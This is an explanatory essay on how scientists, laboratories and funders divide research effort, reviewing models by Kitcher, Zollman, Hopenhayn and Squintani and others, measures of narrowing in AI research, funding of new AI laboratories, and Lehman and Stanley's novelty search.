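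Much of the conflict comes from the two sides comparing prize-seekers with different things. Kitcher and Strevens compare them with scientists who all choose the best-looking approach, whereas Dasgupta and Maskin compare them with an ideal division of researchers. Both sides are right in the example of the 20 chemists, where the prize moves five people off the favourite but the best number is eight.

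At that point, one more chemist moving from X-rays to models would raise the group's chance of success by 1.3 percentage points. But her own chance of the prize would fall from 3.8% to 3.5%, so she stays. Prize-seekers compare the average return on each approach rather than how much one more person would add to the group's chance of success. If a chemist's reward matched what she added, she would move, and the group would reach the best division. But nobody can measure what each person adds, so actual prizes reward people for working on the approach that succeeded.

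The two sides also make different assumptions about which approaches can succeed together. Only one of Kitcher's methods can work, so a chemist who leaves the crowd never has to share the reward with it. In Dasgupta and Maskin's main model, similar projects tend to succeed together, and a laboratory has to choose how far to move from its rival. They concede in a footnote that basic research sometimes has only one right approach, so one project's success may mean another's failure. Adding that assumption to the example of the two laboratories makes switching worthwhile at a 20% chance instead of 25%, which narrows but does not close the gap between private and social interests.

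All of them treat a second success as nearly worthless, but for general intelligence it could be very valuable if the slower route were easier to supervise. A reward for finishing first would then draw too few people to the safer route, even if it spread them well among the fast ones.

### Crowding into the best problems

These models concern different approaches to one problem, but a researcher can also choose among problems. *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) finds that competition leads too many people to work on problems with high returns, even when whoever solves a problem receives its full value to society.

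They use an example with two researchers and two problems, one worth 3 and the other worth 1. A researcher working alone on a problem has a 3/8 chance of solving it in each period. Two working together have a 1/2 chance, so the second adds only 1/8. With only one period, putting both researchers on the more valuable problem is exactly as good for society as putting one on each.

With two periods, it is better for the two researchers to start on different problems. This yields 2.55 on average, against 2.50 if both start on the valuable problem. An unsolved problem remains available in the second period, and it is better to have the valuable one left over than the minor one. But if one researcher is already on the valuable problem, the other can expect 1.25 by joining and only 0.90 by taking the minor one. She joins, because most of the benefit of leaving good problems for later would go to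 other people.

The loss in this example is tiny, but it can be larger. In a model with many problems, where researchers don't move on after a discovery, Hopenhayn and Squintani calculate that an ideal division could produce up to about 20% more value than competition does. They think the losses may be much larger when researchers can move on. Patents cannot correct this, because they give rights to a solution, and crowding happens while the problem is still open to everyone.

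A problem can be "hot" because it is easy or because it is important, since either gives a high return for the effort. Researchers could therefore crowd into small improvements to language models even if nobody overestimates how much those improvements matter.

Crowding can occur even without a race. *Maximizing the value of science* (Mandler, 2011) models scientists who never duplicate one another's projects and who each choose the available project with the highest expected value. They still start too few new fields. Suppose a project in an established field is worth 1, and the first project in a new field is equally likely to be worth 3 or −3. The new field's first project has an expected value of 0, so a scientist choosing between them stays in the established field. But if she tried the new field and it turned out well, ten later scientists could each do a project worth 3 instead of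 1, and if it turned out badly they could ignore it. On average, she would lose 1 and they would gain 10 in total. Counting citations would give her some credit for their work, but Mandler finds that this does not always solve the problem, since a field that fails brings no citations.

Even if individual researchers made better choices, the way new laboratories form could cancel the benefit. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (O'Connor, 2019) simulates 100 laboratories, some cautious and some bold. Cautious projects succeed 80% of the time and earn a little credit, while bold ones succeed less often but earn more. When a laboratory closes, a student from one of the most successful laboratories starts a new one and works in the style they learned there.

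This kind of competition can favour boldness over caution, because a few bold laboratories do so well that their students take most of the openings. The result depends on whether students inherit their supervisor's success as well as the taste for risk. Students can continue a reliable programme more easily than they can repeat a successful gamble. O'Connor finds that when students of bold supervisors don't inherit their success, the field becomes more cautious over time, even if nobody in it changes their mind.

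### Learning from one another too quickly

In the models so far, scientists know the odds, or at least agree on them. Real scientists learn the odds by trying things and reading about what others have tried. Zollman (2009) studies this with a *bandit problem*, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). A gambler faces two machines that pay out at different rates and can learn a machine's rate only by playing it. Here the gamblers are scientists and the machines are two methods.

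Each simulated scientist starts with a random opinion of both methods. Two numbers represent her opinion of a method, $\alpha$ for successes and $\beta$ for failures, as if she had already seen that many of each. Her estimate of its success rate is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. In every round she

1. chooses the method with the higher estimate and tries it 1,000 times;
2. sees her own results and those of the scientists she is in contact with;
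3. adds the new successes to $\alpha$ and the new failures to $\beta$, for whichever methods she has seen results.

After 10,000 rounds, Zollman checks whether everyone has settled on the better method.

A scientist learns nothing about a method that neither she nor her contacts are using, so she can stay wrong about it. Suppose she thinks method A works 25% of the time and method B works 75% of the time. She is right about B, but A actually works 80% of the time. She uses B, it performs as expected, and she never discovers her mistake about A. A colleague who was still trying A could correct her.

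Zollman compared communities in which every scientist sees all the results with communities arranged in a ring, where each scientist sees only two neighbours' results. The ring was more likely to settle on the better method. When everyone sees all the results, a run of bad luck with the better method can lead the whole community to abandon it at once, and then nobody collects the results that would change their minds. In a ring, bad results spread slowly, so someone is usually still trying the method when its results improve.

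His historical example is peptic ulcers. Since the 1870s doctors had suspected that either bacteria or stomach acid caused them. In 1954 a prominent specialist, Palmer, examined tissue from more than 1,000 patients, found no bacteria living in the stomach and concluded that earlier sightings were contamination. Most researchers dropped the bacterial theory. A Greek doctor, John Lykoudis, began treating ulcer patients with antibiotics in 1958, apparently with great success, but he could not get his results published and the authorities eventually fined him. Palmer had used a stain that doesn't show these bacteria well. Robin Warren used a different one and saw them in 1979, and he and Barry Marshall won a Nobel Prize in 2005 for showing that they cause most ulcers.

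In this case, as in the model, researchers stopped collecting evidence on the better theory. But they stopped because Palmer's method was faulty, and he would have missed the bacteria even in 10,000 patients. In the model, results mislead researchers only by chance, which larger samples make less likely.

Stubbornness can also keep a community from settling on one approach too early. When Zollman gave his simulated scientists very strong initial opinions, full sharing became the best arrangement, because nobody gave up too early and everyone eventually saw enough evidence. When he combined strong opinions with little sharing, many communities failed to agree even after 10,000 rounds. A community therefore needs *transient diversity*, a period in which it pursues several approaches before it settles on one.

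### Is general intelligence a hard enough problem?

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the simulations with other settings and found that the advantage of sharing less is often too small to detect. Zollman's two methods had nearly equal success rates, 50% and 49.9%. With ten scientists and 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage fell to less than two percentage points when the better method's rate was raised to 51%, and disappeared at 52.5%.

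The ring's advantage also shrinks as the community grows. With 100 scientists and a difference of 0.1 points, the fully connected community found the better method in 99.1% of runs, and the ring found it in all of them. But the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the connected community, and few people would wait about a hundred times as long for such a small gain.

Sharing less therefore helps only when learning is hard, which in these models means the methods are nearly equal, the community is small, or each round produces little data. Rosenstock and colleagues find it odd to respond to a shortage of evidence by hiding some of it. They would prefer that scientists keep testing both options or demand more data before rejecting one.

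A related model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman supports the first suggestion. Its scientists sometimes try the option that looks worse. The ring does better than the connected community when they do so 5% of the time, but worse when they do so 35% of the time. Rosenstock and colleagues found that both effects fade as the difference between the options becomes easier to see.

Choosing a better optimiser for language models is not very hard in this sense. Thousands of people can run the comparison, and each small trial produces usable data, even if the results don't always carry over to larger models. If researchers abandon a good optimiser after some bad results, they will probably get another chance to notice that it works.

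The choice between routes is harder. Only a few organisations can afford a large trial, so the community is effectively small, and one failed trial may be all the evidence anyone gets for years. Nobody knows whether the routes are nearly equally good. One might work and the rest fail completely, but the winner would be obvious only after it had produced something. In Zollman's model, even the worse method succeeds about half the time, so scientists get evidence regularly. A route to general intelligence may produce nothing convincing for a decade, as happened with neural networks for much of their history. His model doesn't cover such a case, but a community that reacts quickly to early results seems likely to do badly in that situation.

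News in AI spreads quickly, which is a danger by Zollman's argument. When a company announces that it has dropped a method, everyone hears within days, as when MiniMax went back to full attention and people online declared the alternatives dead. Commercial secrecy may help keep different approaches going, since laboratories don't always know what their rivals have found. In Mandler's example from particle physics, most Western physicists had given up on quantum field theory in the late 1960s, while an isolated group in the Soviet Union continued to develop the part of it that later became the standard account of three fundamental forces. But isolation preserves bad ideas just as well, and nobody has counted the isolated groups that were wrong.

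### Searching a landscape

A bandit problem starts with a fixed list of options, so it leaves out the search for new ones. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, represent research approaches as points on a map. The height of each point is the importance of what that approach would reveal, and scientists learn a point's height only by going there. They start at scattered points and look for hills.

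Among the scientists, *followers* prefer approaches that others nearby have already tried with good results, while *mavericks* avoid approaches that others have tried. Weisberg and Muldoon found that mavericks made followers more productive, and concluded that a mixture of the two is ideal in many fields.

The evidence for this idea turned out to be weak, although the idea is attractive because it gives both kinds of scientist a useful job. In 2015 J. McKenzie Alexander, Johannes Himmelreich and Christopher Thompson found errors behind the model's conclusions. They argued that deliberately seeking novelty need not be the best strategy, and that the model had not shown any benefit from dividing the labour. They then studied more complicated landscapes and came to doubt that learning from others helps much there.

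Their correction removes one argument for supporting mavericks, but it doesn't show that mavericks are useless. It leaves the simpler argument from Kitcher's example, that the twentieth person on an approach usually adds less than the first person on another. The correction also doesn't help anyone decide what share of a field should be mavericks, because that depends on the shape of the landscape, and nobody knows the shape of the landscape of routes to general intelligence.

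### Which remedies could work

Restricting communication is the least promising way to keep a field diverse. Scientists want to share results, others need them, and Rosenstock and colleagues' simulations show how much time a community could lose. Keeping teams apart briefly on one task makes more sense. In the Event Horizon Telescope project, four teams turned the same data into pictures of a black hole without talking to one another. When the pictures looked alike, the teams had good reason to believe they hadn't copied each other's mistakes. A laboratory could likewise have two teams evaluate a new architecture independently.

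Researchers don't need encouragement to be stubborn. Many already are, and the harm from a stubborn majority outweighs the benefit of a stubborn minority. In medicine, a doctor also can't ethically give patients a treatment she believes is worse, however useful the data would be.

Funders have a better tool, because they can support an approach without asking anyone to believe in it. They could spend most of their money on the leading approaches and reserve a smaller share for the others. Where changing direction requires new equipment or retraining, that smaller share should go to long grants, since a laboratory that closes after two bad years can't easily reopen. Researchers who take these grants accept a higher risk of ending up with nothing, so it would be fair to offer them better pay or more secure jobs. Viola (2015) argues in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* that a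 good division of research labor depends on institutions and not only on an invisible hand. Hopenhayn and Squintani suggest subsidising less profitable lines of research, partly through a levy on patent profits.

A funder still has to decide which neglected approaches deserve the money, and reviewers are poor judges of that. A lottery can help when reviewers disagree for good reasons, though for an easy problem it would mostly waste money. The funder would reject the clearly bad proposals, perhaps accept a few outstanding ones, and draw lots for the rest, with better odds for the ones reviewers prefer. This keeps a shared prejudice from excluding the same kind of idea every year.

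Recruiting people with different backgrounds is another option, and it carries little risk. They may propose ideas that are not on the existing list of options, which none of the funding schemes can guarantee. Huang, in *Landscapes and Bandits*, combines the two kinds of model and finds that demographic diversity helps most when the members of a group otherwise work in the same way. Huang's groups were simulated, but the result suggests starting with laboratories where everyone had the same training.

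The main difficulty in AI is that public funders control only a small part of the research. A company can read everything universities publish and keep its own results private, so it learns more than they do. Zollman's model suggests that universities also go on testing doubtful methods for longer because they see less evidence, and the company learns from those tests without having to run them. A rule that made companies publish failed trials after, say, two years would give universities some of the same benefit. Because the rule might also discourage companies from running the trials, the delay would have to be long enough to leave them an advantage. For the most capable systems, a regulator would also have to exempt results that would help people misuse them.

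## Is AI research narrowing?

In theory, competition leads rival laboratories to choose projects that are too similar. Several groups have looked for signs of this in AI by measuring the variety of topics in published papers. They agree that research on language models has grown enormously, but disagree about whether the field as a whole has narrowed.

### Diversity up to 2020

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, began with 1.84 million papers from arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before peer review. They picked out the AI papers and used software to group words that tend to appear in the same abstracts, which gave them more than 550 usable topics.

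They used three kinds of measure. *Balance* is how evenly the papers divide among the topics. Martin Weitzman's measure adds up how different the topics are from one another, however few papers each one has. The Rao–Stirling measure combines the two:

$$\sum_{i \neq j} d_{ij}\,p_i\,p_j$$

Here $p_i$ is topic $i$'s share of the papers, and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between topics $i$ and $j$, which is small if they often occur together. Suppose a field has four topics with a quarter of the papers each. If they are all variations on language models, with distances of 0.1, the total is 0.075. If they are four very different methods, with distances of 0.9, the total is 0.675, although balance is the same.

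Two measures of diversity, balance and Rao–Stirling, rose strongly after 2012 and stopped rising in 2017. Weitzman's measure rose earlier and more smoothly. Klinger and colleagues got similar results with different topic-modelling software and a different way of choosing papers, though in some versions diversity fell slightly at the end. They call this "broadly consistent" with narrowing, which somewhat overstates the evidence, since the results mostly show a plateau. They also acknowledge that their measures are based on each topic's share of research, so a fast-growing field could explore many more ideas without looking more diverse.

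The difference between companies and universities was clearer. In random samples of 1,000 papers, those with a company author were less diverse on every measure. Companies concentrated on language, vision, recommendation systems and hardware for deep learning, while universities did more on health, law and ethics. Much of this gap is unrelated to routes to general intelligence. Research on MRI scans, for example, wouldn't provide another route if language models failed. But companies also did less work on symbolic and evolutionary methods, which are alternative routes.

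The gap is harder to see when organisations are compared one by one. With the number of papers held constant, companies were narrower in all 12 estimates on the balance and Rao–Stirling measures, but only three estimates were clearly different from zero. The narrowest organisations included Google and Microsoft, but also MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon, though the margins of error were wide. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) reports a similar pattern in newer data, where papers with an industry author tend to combine topics in more conventional ways.

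### Counts from the language-model years

Klinger and colleagues' data end in August 2020, three months after GPT-3 appeared. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) counted keywords in 80,814 papers from five leading conferences between 2017 and 2025.

| Keyword | Papers in 2023 | Papers in 2025 | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 944 | 3,720 | 18.8% |
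| Diffusion model | 757 | 2,101 | 10.6% |
| State space model | 3 | 42 | 0.2% |
| World model | 4 | 40 | 0.2% |
| All papers | 12,121 | 19,800 | |

Diffusion models, which mostly generate images and video, start from random noise and remove it step by step. State space models are a newer kind of recurrent network and one of the main rivals to the transformer. The table exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because its first two rows cover families of related keywords and the next two cover only a single keyword each. Even so, very little work was published on two well-known alternatives compared with language models.

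Khanbayov and Kurban conclude that effort is concentrating on fewer themes. Their best evidence comes from ACL, the main conference on language processing, where the top five topics take a growing share of the papers and several older topics have stalled or shrunk. Across all five conferences, though, the field grew fast enough that most other work grew even as language models took a larger share. The number of papers *without* a language-model keyword nearly doubled, from about 8,400 in 2022 to about 16,100 in 2025.

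That share depends heavily on how one counts. Khanbayov and Kurban's label "large language models" covers about 10% of the papers at ACL in 2025. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025) puts the share at over 60% for the main language conferences in 2024 and around 20% for the general machine-learning conferences.

Researchers also move between conferences. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) finds that active language researchers published about 4% of their work at general machine-learning conferences in 2015 and 31% in 2025. Some of the growth in language papers at those conferences therefore comes from researchers who already worked on language but used to publish elsewhere.

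The leading conferences may also be a poor sample of the field. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) compares two of them, NeurIPS and ICML, with ICLR, a conference founded in 2013 around deep learning. Papers at NeurIPS and ICML grew more like those at ICLR, while other machine-learning papers became less similar to those at all three. Regional conferences publish some work that the big ones rarely accept, such as research on Portuguese at the Brazilian conference BRACIS. But *Eleven Years of BRACIS* (2026) finds that language models accounted for none of the conference's papers before 2020 and 19% by 2024.

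*Paper Espresso* (2026) comes to the opposite conclusion from Khanbayov and Kurban, that AI research is "broadening, not converging". Its main measure is entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

which is highest when all topics are equally common. The result was a steady 7.9 bits, the same as for about 240 equally common topics, and up to 408 new topics appeared in a month. A steady entropy means that the spread of papers hasn't changed, though. Klinger and colleagues found a flat line too, and took it as a sign of narrowing. Nor does entropy take account of distance, so a new way to fine-tune a language model counts as much as an entirely different kind of learning.

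Computer science papers became more alike between 2015 and 2025, while most of science stayed as varied as before, according to *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026). The study, which tested whether AI tools had narrowed scientists' choice of topics, measured how much the vocabulary of random pairs of papers differed in each year. It attributes the change in computer science to the field gathering around deep learning and generative AI.

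Judging by the counts, work at the most prestigious conferences has concentrated on a few related methods, but nobody has shown that the total number of ideas under study has fallen.

### Does AI behave like other large fields?

In 2021 Johan Chu and James Evans argued, from an analysis of 90 million papers, that very large fields have trouble renewing themselves. They found that as a field publishes more, new papers have less influence on it, measured by their share of citations, as an immunologist explains in *Analyzing some concepts of immune regulation of the last three decades*. Established work becomes harder to challenge, and progress doesn't keep pace with the number of papers. This is probably because nobody can read everything, so researchers keep citing papers that are already well known.

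The five AI conferences that Khanbayov and Kurban studied published eight times as many papers in 2025 as in 2017, but the field's topics still turn over quickly. Neural machine translation was a leading subject at ACL in 2019 and had stopped growing by 2022. Diffusion models went from almost nothing to over 2,000 papers a year in about four years, in a field that was already crowded. According to *Paper Espresso*, a typical topic takes eight months to peak and loses half its prominence in the next month, which looks more like fashion than an entrenched canon.

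AI's methods have changed much less than its topics. Most of the topics that have come and gone since 2017 used the transformer, and the paper that introduced it that year has over 100,000 citations. AI's methods therefore fit Chu and Evans's pattern fairly well, but its topics fit it badly. The methods matter more for choosing between routes to general intelligence, because a field can change its topics every year without testing whether another kind of system would do better.

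### What a count of papers leaves out

Companies don't publish all their research. Before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, a count of papers would have shown little of the work that produced it. If companies publish less, published research can also become narrower or broader even when the research being done stays the same.

Labels can hide variety too. Mint reports that Stefano Ermon, a computer scientist at Stanford, founded a company called Inception to generate text and code with diffusion models. Diffusion is a serious alternative to predicting one word after another, but it might be grouped with other language models in a keyword count. Labels can also make one method look like several, since papers on "reasoning", "agents" and "retrieval" now often describe experiments on the same few language models.

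The largest omission in paper counts is computation. A paper describing a week's work on a single chip counts the same as one describing a training run that cost $100 million. Suppose ten routes have equal numbers of papers, which gives an entropy of 3.3 bits. If one route gets 91% of the computing and the others get 1% each, the entropy of the computing is only 0.7 bits, equivalent to fewer than two routes with equal shares. Both figures are correct, because the first measures how many ideas people are thinking about and the second measures how many are getting a serious trial.

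The second figure matters more than the first for approaches that show few results until someone has built a large system, but nobody outside the companies can calculate it.

### The complaint and the reply

The best-known complaint that AI research is narrowing comes from Llion Jones, who co-invented the transformer and now helps run Sakana AI. In a talk at the TED AI conference, according to VentureBeat, he argued that record amounts of money and talent had caused the narrowing, because investors want returns and researchers need to stand out in a crowded field. He said that anyone doing standard AI research has to assume three or four other groups are working on much the same thing, so people rush their papers to publish first. He doubted that high pay helps, since someone hired for a million dollars a year may feel obliged to prove their worth quickly with an easy result.

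Jerry Tworek's complaint is about one company, OpenAI. The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* reports that he led the work on its reasoning models o1 and o3, and left because fundamental research on new architectures was no longer a priority there. Rzeczpospolita's *Polski naukowiec z OpenAI chce zbudować własne imperium. Miliard dolarów na start* (2026), drawing on Wired's reporting, adds that he had trouble getting resources for his next projects and disagreed with OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, about direction.

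Thore Graepel, who helped create AlphaGo and left Google DeepMind in 2026, told Butcher that the big laboratories are so focused on scaling that "a lot of other research is falling by the wayside" (Butcher, 2026, *AlphaGo co-creator comes out of stealth with startup to kill hallucinations*).

All three men have worked inside the laboratories they criticise, so they know what gets resources there. But they also run start-ups whose appeal to investors and recruits depends on the claim that the large laboratories are neglecting something. Tworek's career is partly a counterexample to that claim, because the same company backed his earlier research bet, which became one of the most important advances of the decade.

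The usual reply is that funding goes to methods that work. Language models have kept improving, and a researcher who builds on them can get a useful result in months. Jones partly agrees. He said that if the current technology were worse, more people would be looking for something better, and that there is still plenty of important work to do on transformers. He claims only that the field has enough talent to explore more.

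Large laboratories fund alternatives as well. Google DeepMind does its own research on world models, and Sutskever has said that OpenAI divides its research spending among many lines of work. Leading conferences also accept some unusual ideas. NeurIPS gave a spotlight to Sakana's "continuous thought machine", a neural network with a brain-like form of synchronisation. The project began when Jones gave an employee a week to try the idea.

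The reply explains convincingly why so many people work on language models, but it is a weaker defence of how the field now divides its effort. A method can deserve most of the field's resources and still get too many, if the last hundred people to join it would have achieved more elsewhere. Success in today's products is also weak evidence about which route will still be improving in ten years. But Jones's complaint about pressure from investors is hard to reconcile with where some of them have invested since 2024.

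### The neolabs

A *neolab* is a privately funded AI laboratory, usually founded since 2024, that puts long-term research ahead of products. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* reports that The Economist counted 29 founded over two years, with $23 billion in combined funding. In *the rise of the neolab*, the investment firm Radical Ventures, which backs some of them, counts more than 40, with $40 billion raised over three years. Neither figure is exact, because the term has no agreed definition.

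| Laboratory | Reported funding | Main bet |
|---|---|---|
| SSI | $8 billion | An undisclosed way for machines to learn better |
| Thinking Machines Lab | $2 billion | AI that extends people's will and judgement |
| Reflection AI | $2 billion | An open-source model |
| Discovery Loop | $1.2 billion | Automated loops of experiment and improvement |
| Flapping Airplanes | $1.2 billion | Learning from far less data |
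| AMI Labs | About $1 billion | World models |
| Core Automation | Seeking $0.5–1 billion in January 2026 | Models that keep learning from experience |
| Humans& | $480 million | AI that helps people work together |
| Periodic Labs | $300 million | Automating scientific research |
| Noeri | $110 million | AI that improves itself |
| Metis Reasoning | Not disclosed | Neural networks with a separate, explicit store of knowledge |

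SSI's total includes the $3 billion it raised earlier and $5 billion that Nvidia has since added. Ámbito's *Neolabs* reports that Flapping Airplanes raised $180 million in January 2026 and another $1 billion later in the year. Core Automation is Tworek's company, and Metis Reasoning is Graepel's. Jeff Dean, until recently chief scientist at Google DeepMind, leads Discovery Loop. EconoTimes' *AI Startup Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (2026) reports its funding. *Noeri raises $110m from Menlo and Nvidia for self-improving AI* (Dina, 2026) covers Noeri, which Stanford professors founded.

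Not all of this money supports new routes. An open-source model or a tool for collaboration may be a good business, but we would learn little from its success about whether language models are enough for general intelligence. SSI, AMI Labs, Flapping Airplanes, Core Automation and Metis are more clearly exploring new routes. Flapping Airplanes estimates that current models need 100,000 to a million times more data than people do to learn, and its founders are willing to replace gradient descent, the method of small adjustments used to train nearly all neural networks.

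The neolabs have released little so far. Under 35% of those in The Economist's count had a commercial product, and little more than half had published any code, often as a research demonstration. Thinking Machines sells Tinker, a service for adapting existing models. Metis says it has a prototype that can reason about scientific problems at PhD level, but has published no independent tests. Discovery Loop reports over 5,000 automated improvement loops since August 2026, but this count doesn't measure their results.

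One early success was in a narrow field. The business-software company SAP bought Prior Labs in May 2026 and committed more than €1 billion to it. The investment firm NEA explains in *the ai neolab wild west* that SAP did this because general language models don't handle tables of data well enough.

It is too early to judge the neolabs by this record, since most are under three years old and promised long-term research. Some investors still expect little from them. Ashu Garg of Foundation Capital told the Wall Street Journal, in an article carried by Mint, that the "vast majority" would produce something only incrementally better than existing systems, which would not be enough to matter. He was judging their profits, but a neolab could lose all its investors' money and still show the rest of the field whether a route works, provided it publishes what it found.

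### Comparing the money

The largest technology companies spend several hundred billion dollars a year on capital equipment, mostly data centres and chips. The neolabs raised $23 billion over about two years, which is a few per cent of that annual amount. This compares equipment spending with funds raised, so it doesn't show how much the field spends on scaling relative to exploration.

Capital spending pays for buildings and machines that last for years, and many of the machines are used for serving customers or running advertising systems rather than for research. A company can also use the same data centre to train a language model one month and a world model the next. Neolab funding is money that investors have promised or paid, and it has to cover several years of salaries, rent and computing. Some of it will go to the large companies, which rent out their data centres.

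Spending on experiments would be a fairer comparison. Patel pointed out to Sutskever that public estimates put OpenAI's at $5–6 billion a year. If the neolabs spent their $23 billion evenly over four years, they would together spend about as much each year as OpenAI, but split among 29 organisations. That is a lot by university standards and enough for many small trials, but not enough for a very large trial of every route.

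### How independent are the bets?

The neolabs are less varied than they look. SSI, Flapping Airplanes and Core Automation all believe that current models need far too much data and that a better way of learning would fix this. Tworek wants models that need a hundred times less data. If Amodei is right that the inefficiency doesn't matter much, all three could fix it and still fail to overtake the large laboratories. Noeri and Discovery Loop share a different assumption, that AI systems can already do much of the work of improving AI.

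Suppose each of the 29 neolabs has a 5% chance of finding a route that works. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.95^{29}$, or 77%. If instead they fall into four groups, and the laboratories in each group succeed or fail together, the chance is only $1 - 0.95^4$, or 19%. The 5% is invented and the truth must lie between the two cases, but the number of different assumptions clearly matters more than the number of laboratories. SSI makes this harder to judge because it won't say what its idea is. It may be duplicating a rival's work without either of them knowing.

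The people and the money overlap as well. The founders of SSI, Thinking Machines and Core Automation came from OpenAI. Dean invested in Flapping Airplanes before he started Discovery Loop, and Kleiner Perkins has backed both. Nvidia has invested in SSI, Flapping Airplanes and Noeri. If one conspicuous failure scares off shared investors, two laboratories can run out of money together even if their scientific ideas are independent. Ermon seemed to have this risk in mind when he told the Journal that raising money for Inception was "now or never".

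Nvidia's role also makes the hardware lottery relevant again, because ideas that suit its chips will be the easiest to pursue. Metis, which stores knowledge explicitly, and Flapping Airplanes, if it does abandon gradient descent, would hedge better than AMI's world models against a basic limit in how networks now learn.

Finally, some of this exploration may have moved from universities rather than being new. Ermon said he had never seen so much turnover in his decade of teaching, and that it may become harder to train the next generation of researchers. Flapping Airplanes deliberately recruits people who would otherwise have started a PhD. They will have more computing power there than a university could give them, but they will all work on their employer's approach instead of the dozen different ones they might have pursued as students.

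## How should a researcher or laboratory choose a problem?

Researchers who leave a large laboratory or turn down a PhD to explore something new still have to decide what to explore. The usual advice is to choose an ambitious goal and work towards it. John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and led the development of PPO, the algorithm that later helped train ChatGPT, recommends this for most people. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) argues that when a goal is ambitious enough, pursuing it can prevent people from reaching it.

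### The case against aiming at the goal

Someone working towards a goal usually judges her progress by how closely her latest result resembles the goal. She keeps what resembles it more than earlier results did and drops the rest. This works well if every necessary step looks a little more like the goal than the last.

Measuring progress by closeness to the goal can mislead a search. Lehman and Stanley's example is the Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens around a finger at each end when the wearer pulls. She has to push her fingers further in to get them out. If she scored her attempts by how far apart her fingers were, she would reject the one move that works.

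Stanley and Lehman call the intermediate results that make a goal reachable *stepping stones*, and argue that they are harder to predict for more ambitious goals. Woolley (2012), in a dissertation that Stanley supervised, likewise criticizes search programs with a fixed objective for assuming that the intermediate steps will look more and more like the final result.

Work on narrower problems produced two of the technologies behind today's language models. Graphics chips came from video games, and the transformer came from an effort to improve translation. In 2005, a funder who ranked projects by how closely they resembled a talking machine would have put a chatbot with handwritten replies well above a faster chip for games.

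Lehman and Stanley prefer to collect many different results and build on the new ones. In their 2015 book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, they extended the argument from computer programs to science and other human pursuits, where people can follow what interests them.

### How novelty search works

Their evidence comes from a method called *novelty search*, which they tested on simulated robots in a maze. A small neural network steers each robot, using sensors that measure the distance to the nearest walls and a kind of compass that points to the goal. The program has to find a network that can drive the robot from the start to the goal in a fixed time. It works as follows:

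1. Create 250 simple networks and let each one drive a robot.
2. Record where each robot is when the time runs out.
3. Give each network a score for novelty, which is high if its robot ended far from where other robots have ended.
4. Store the most novel results in a permanent archive, so that later robots get little credit for repeating them.
5. Breed new networks from those with the highest scores, making random changes that sometimes add connections.
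6. Repeat until a robot reaches the goal.

The novelty score of a result $x$ is its average distance from its $k$ nearest neighbours, $\mu_1$ to $\mu_k$, among the current robots and the archive:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

For the maze, Lehman and Stanley used the square of the ordinary distance. Suppose the goal is at (0, 10), just behind a wall, and earlier robots got stuck against the wall at (0, 8), (1, 8) and (0, 7). One new robot ends beside them at (1, 7), about 3 units from the goal. Another ends at (6, 2), 10 units from the goal. A program that rewards closeness to the goal will breed from the first robot. With $k$ set to 3, the novelty scores are 1.3 for the first and 64.7 for the second, so novelty search will breed from the second, which may have found the way around the wall.

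Lehman and Stanley ran the same breeding program with three kinds of reward, stopping each run after 250,000 robots if none had reached the goal. The hard maze had dead ends close to the goal, and a robot had to move well away from the goal before reaching it. The table shows how many runs succeeded.

| Maze | Reward for closeness to the goal | Reward for novelty | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
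| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | Not reported |

In the hard maze, rewarding robots for approaching the goal was no better than choosing among them at random. This method always worked eventually in the medium maze, but it took an average of 56,334 robots, compared with 18,274 for novelty search.

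Novelty search had a smaller advantage with a simulated two-legged robot that had to learn to walk. Over 50 runs, its best walkers averaged 4.0 metres in 15 seconds, compared with 2.9 metres for the best walkers selected for distance. Swinging the legs rhythmically is a step towards walking, but a robot that does this falls over at first, so a program that rewards distance tends to discard that robot in favour of one that topples forwards.

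### Are mazes anything like research?

In the hard maze, novelty search needed about 35,000 robots on average to find a solution. A researcher may complete twenty substantial projects in her career, so she can't choose them the way a program chooses among thousands of robots. The method is a better model of a whole field, which perhaps completes enough projects to search this way.

The bottom row of the table is also a problem for applying the method to science. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls, the robots could drive into the empty space outside and keep reaching new places without making useful progress. Research is similarly unbounded. It is easy to produce a variation on the transformer that nobody has tried, but most such variations teach us nothing.

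Novelty search failed in the open maze because there were so many trivial ways to be new, not simply because the space of behaviours was large. In another experiment, they described each robot by 200 points along its path instead of only its final position. This made the number of possible behaviours vastly larger, but novelty search did about as well as before.

Someone also has to decide what counts as different. Lehman and Stanley compared robots by their final positions, which was well suited to a problem about reaching a place. When they compared robots only by distance from the goal, robots in opposite corners could look identical, and the search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. A researcher who doesn't know what is missing from today's AI may not know which differences matter either.

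Some people do reach ambitious goals by aiming at them, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo. Lehman and Stanley can reply that AlphaGo's main components already existed, so the goal was closer than it looked. That reply is reasonable, but it makes their theory hard to use. If we call a goal distant only after people have failed to reach it directly, we can't use its distance to decide whether to try.

Lehman and Stanley accept much of this. They warn readers not to conclude that novelty search is "better" than pursuing an objective, and they expect it to fail in some domains. They also point out that rewarding closeness to the goal did no better than novelty search in the open maze, so novelty search's failure there is not a reason to return to objectives.

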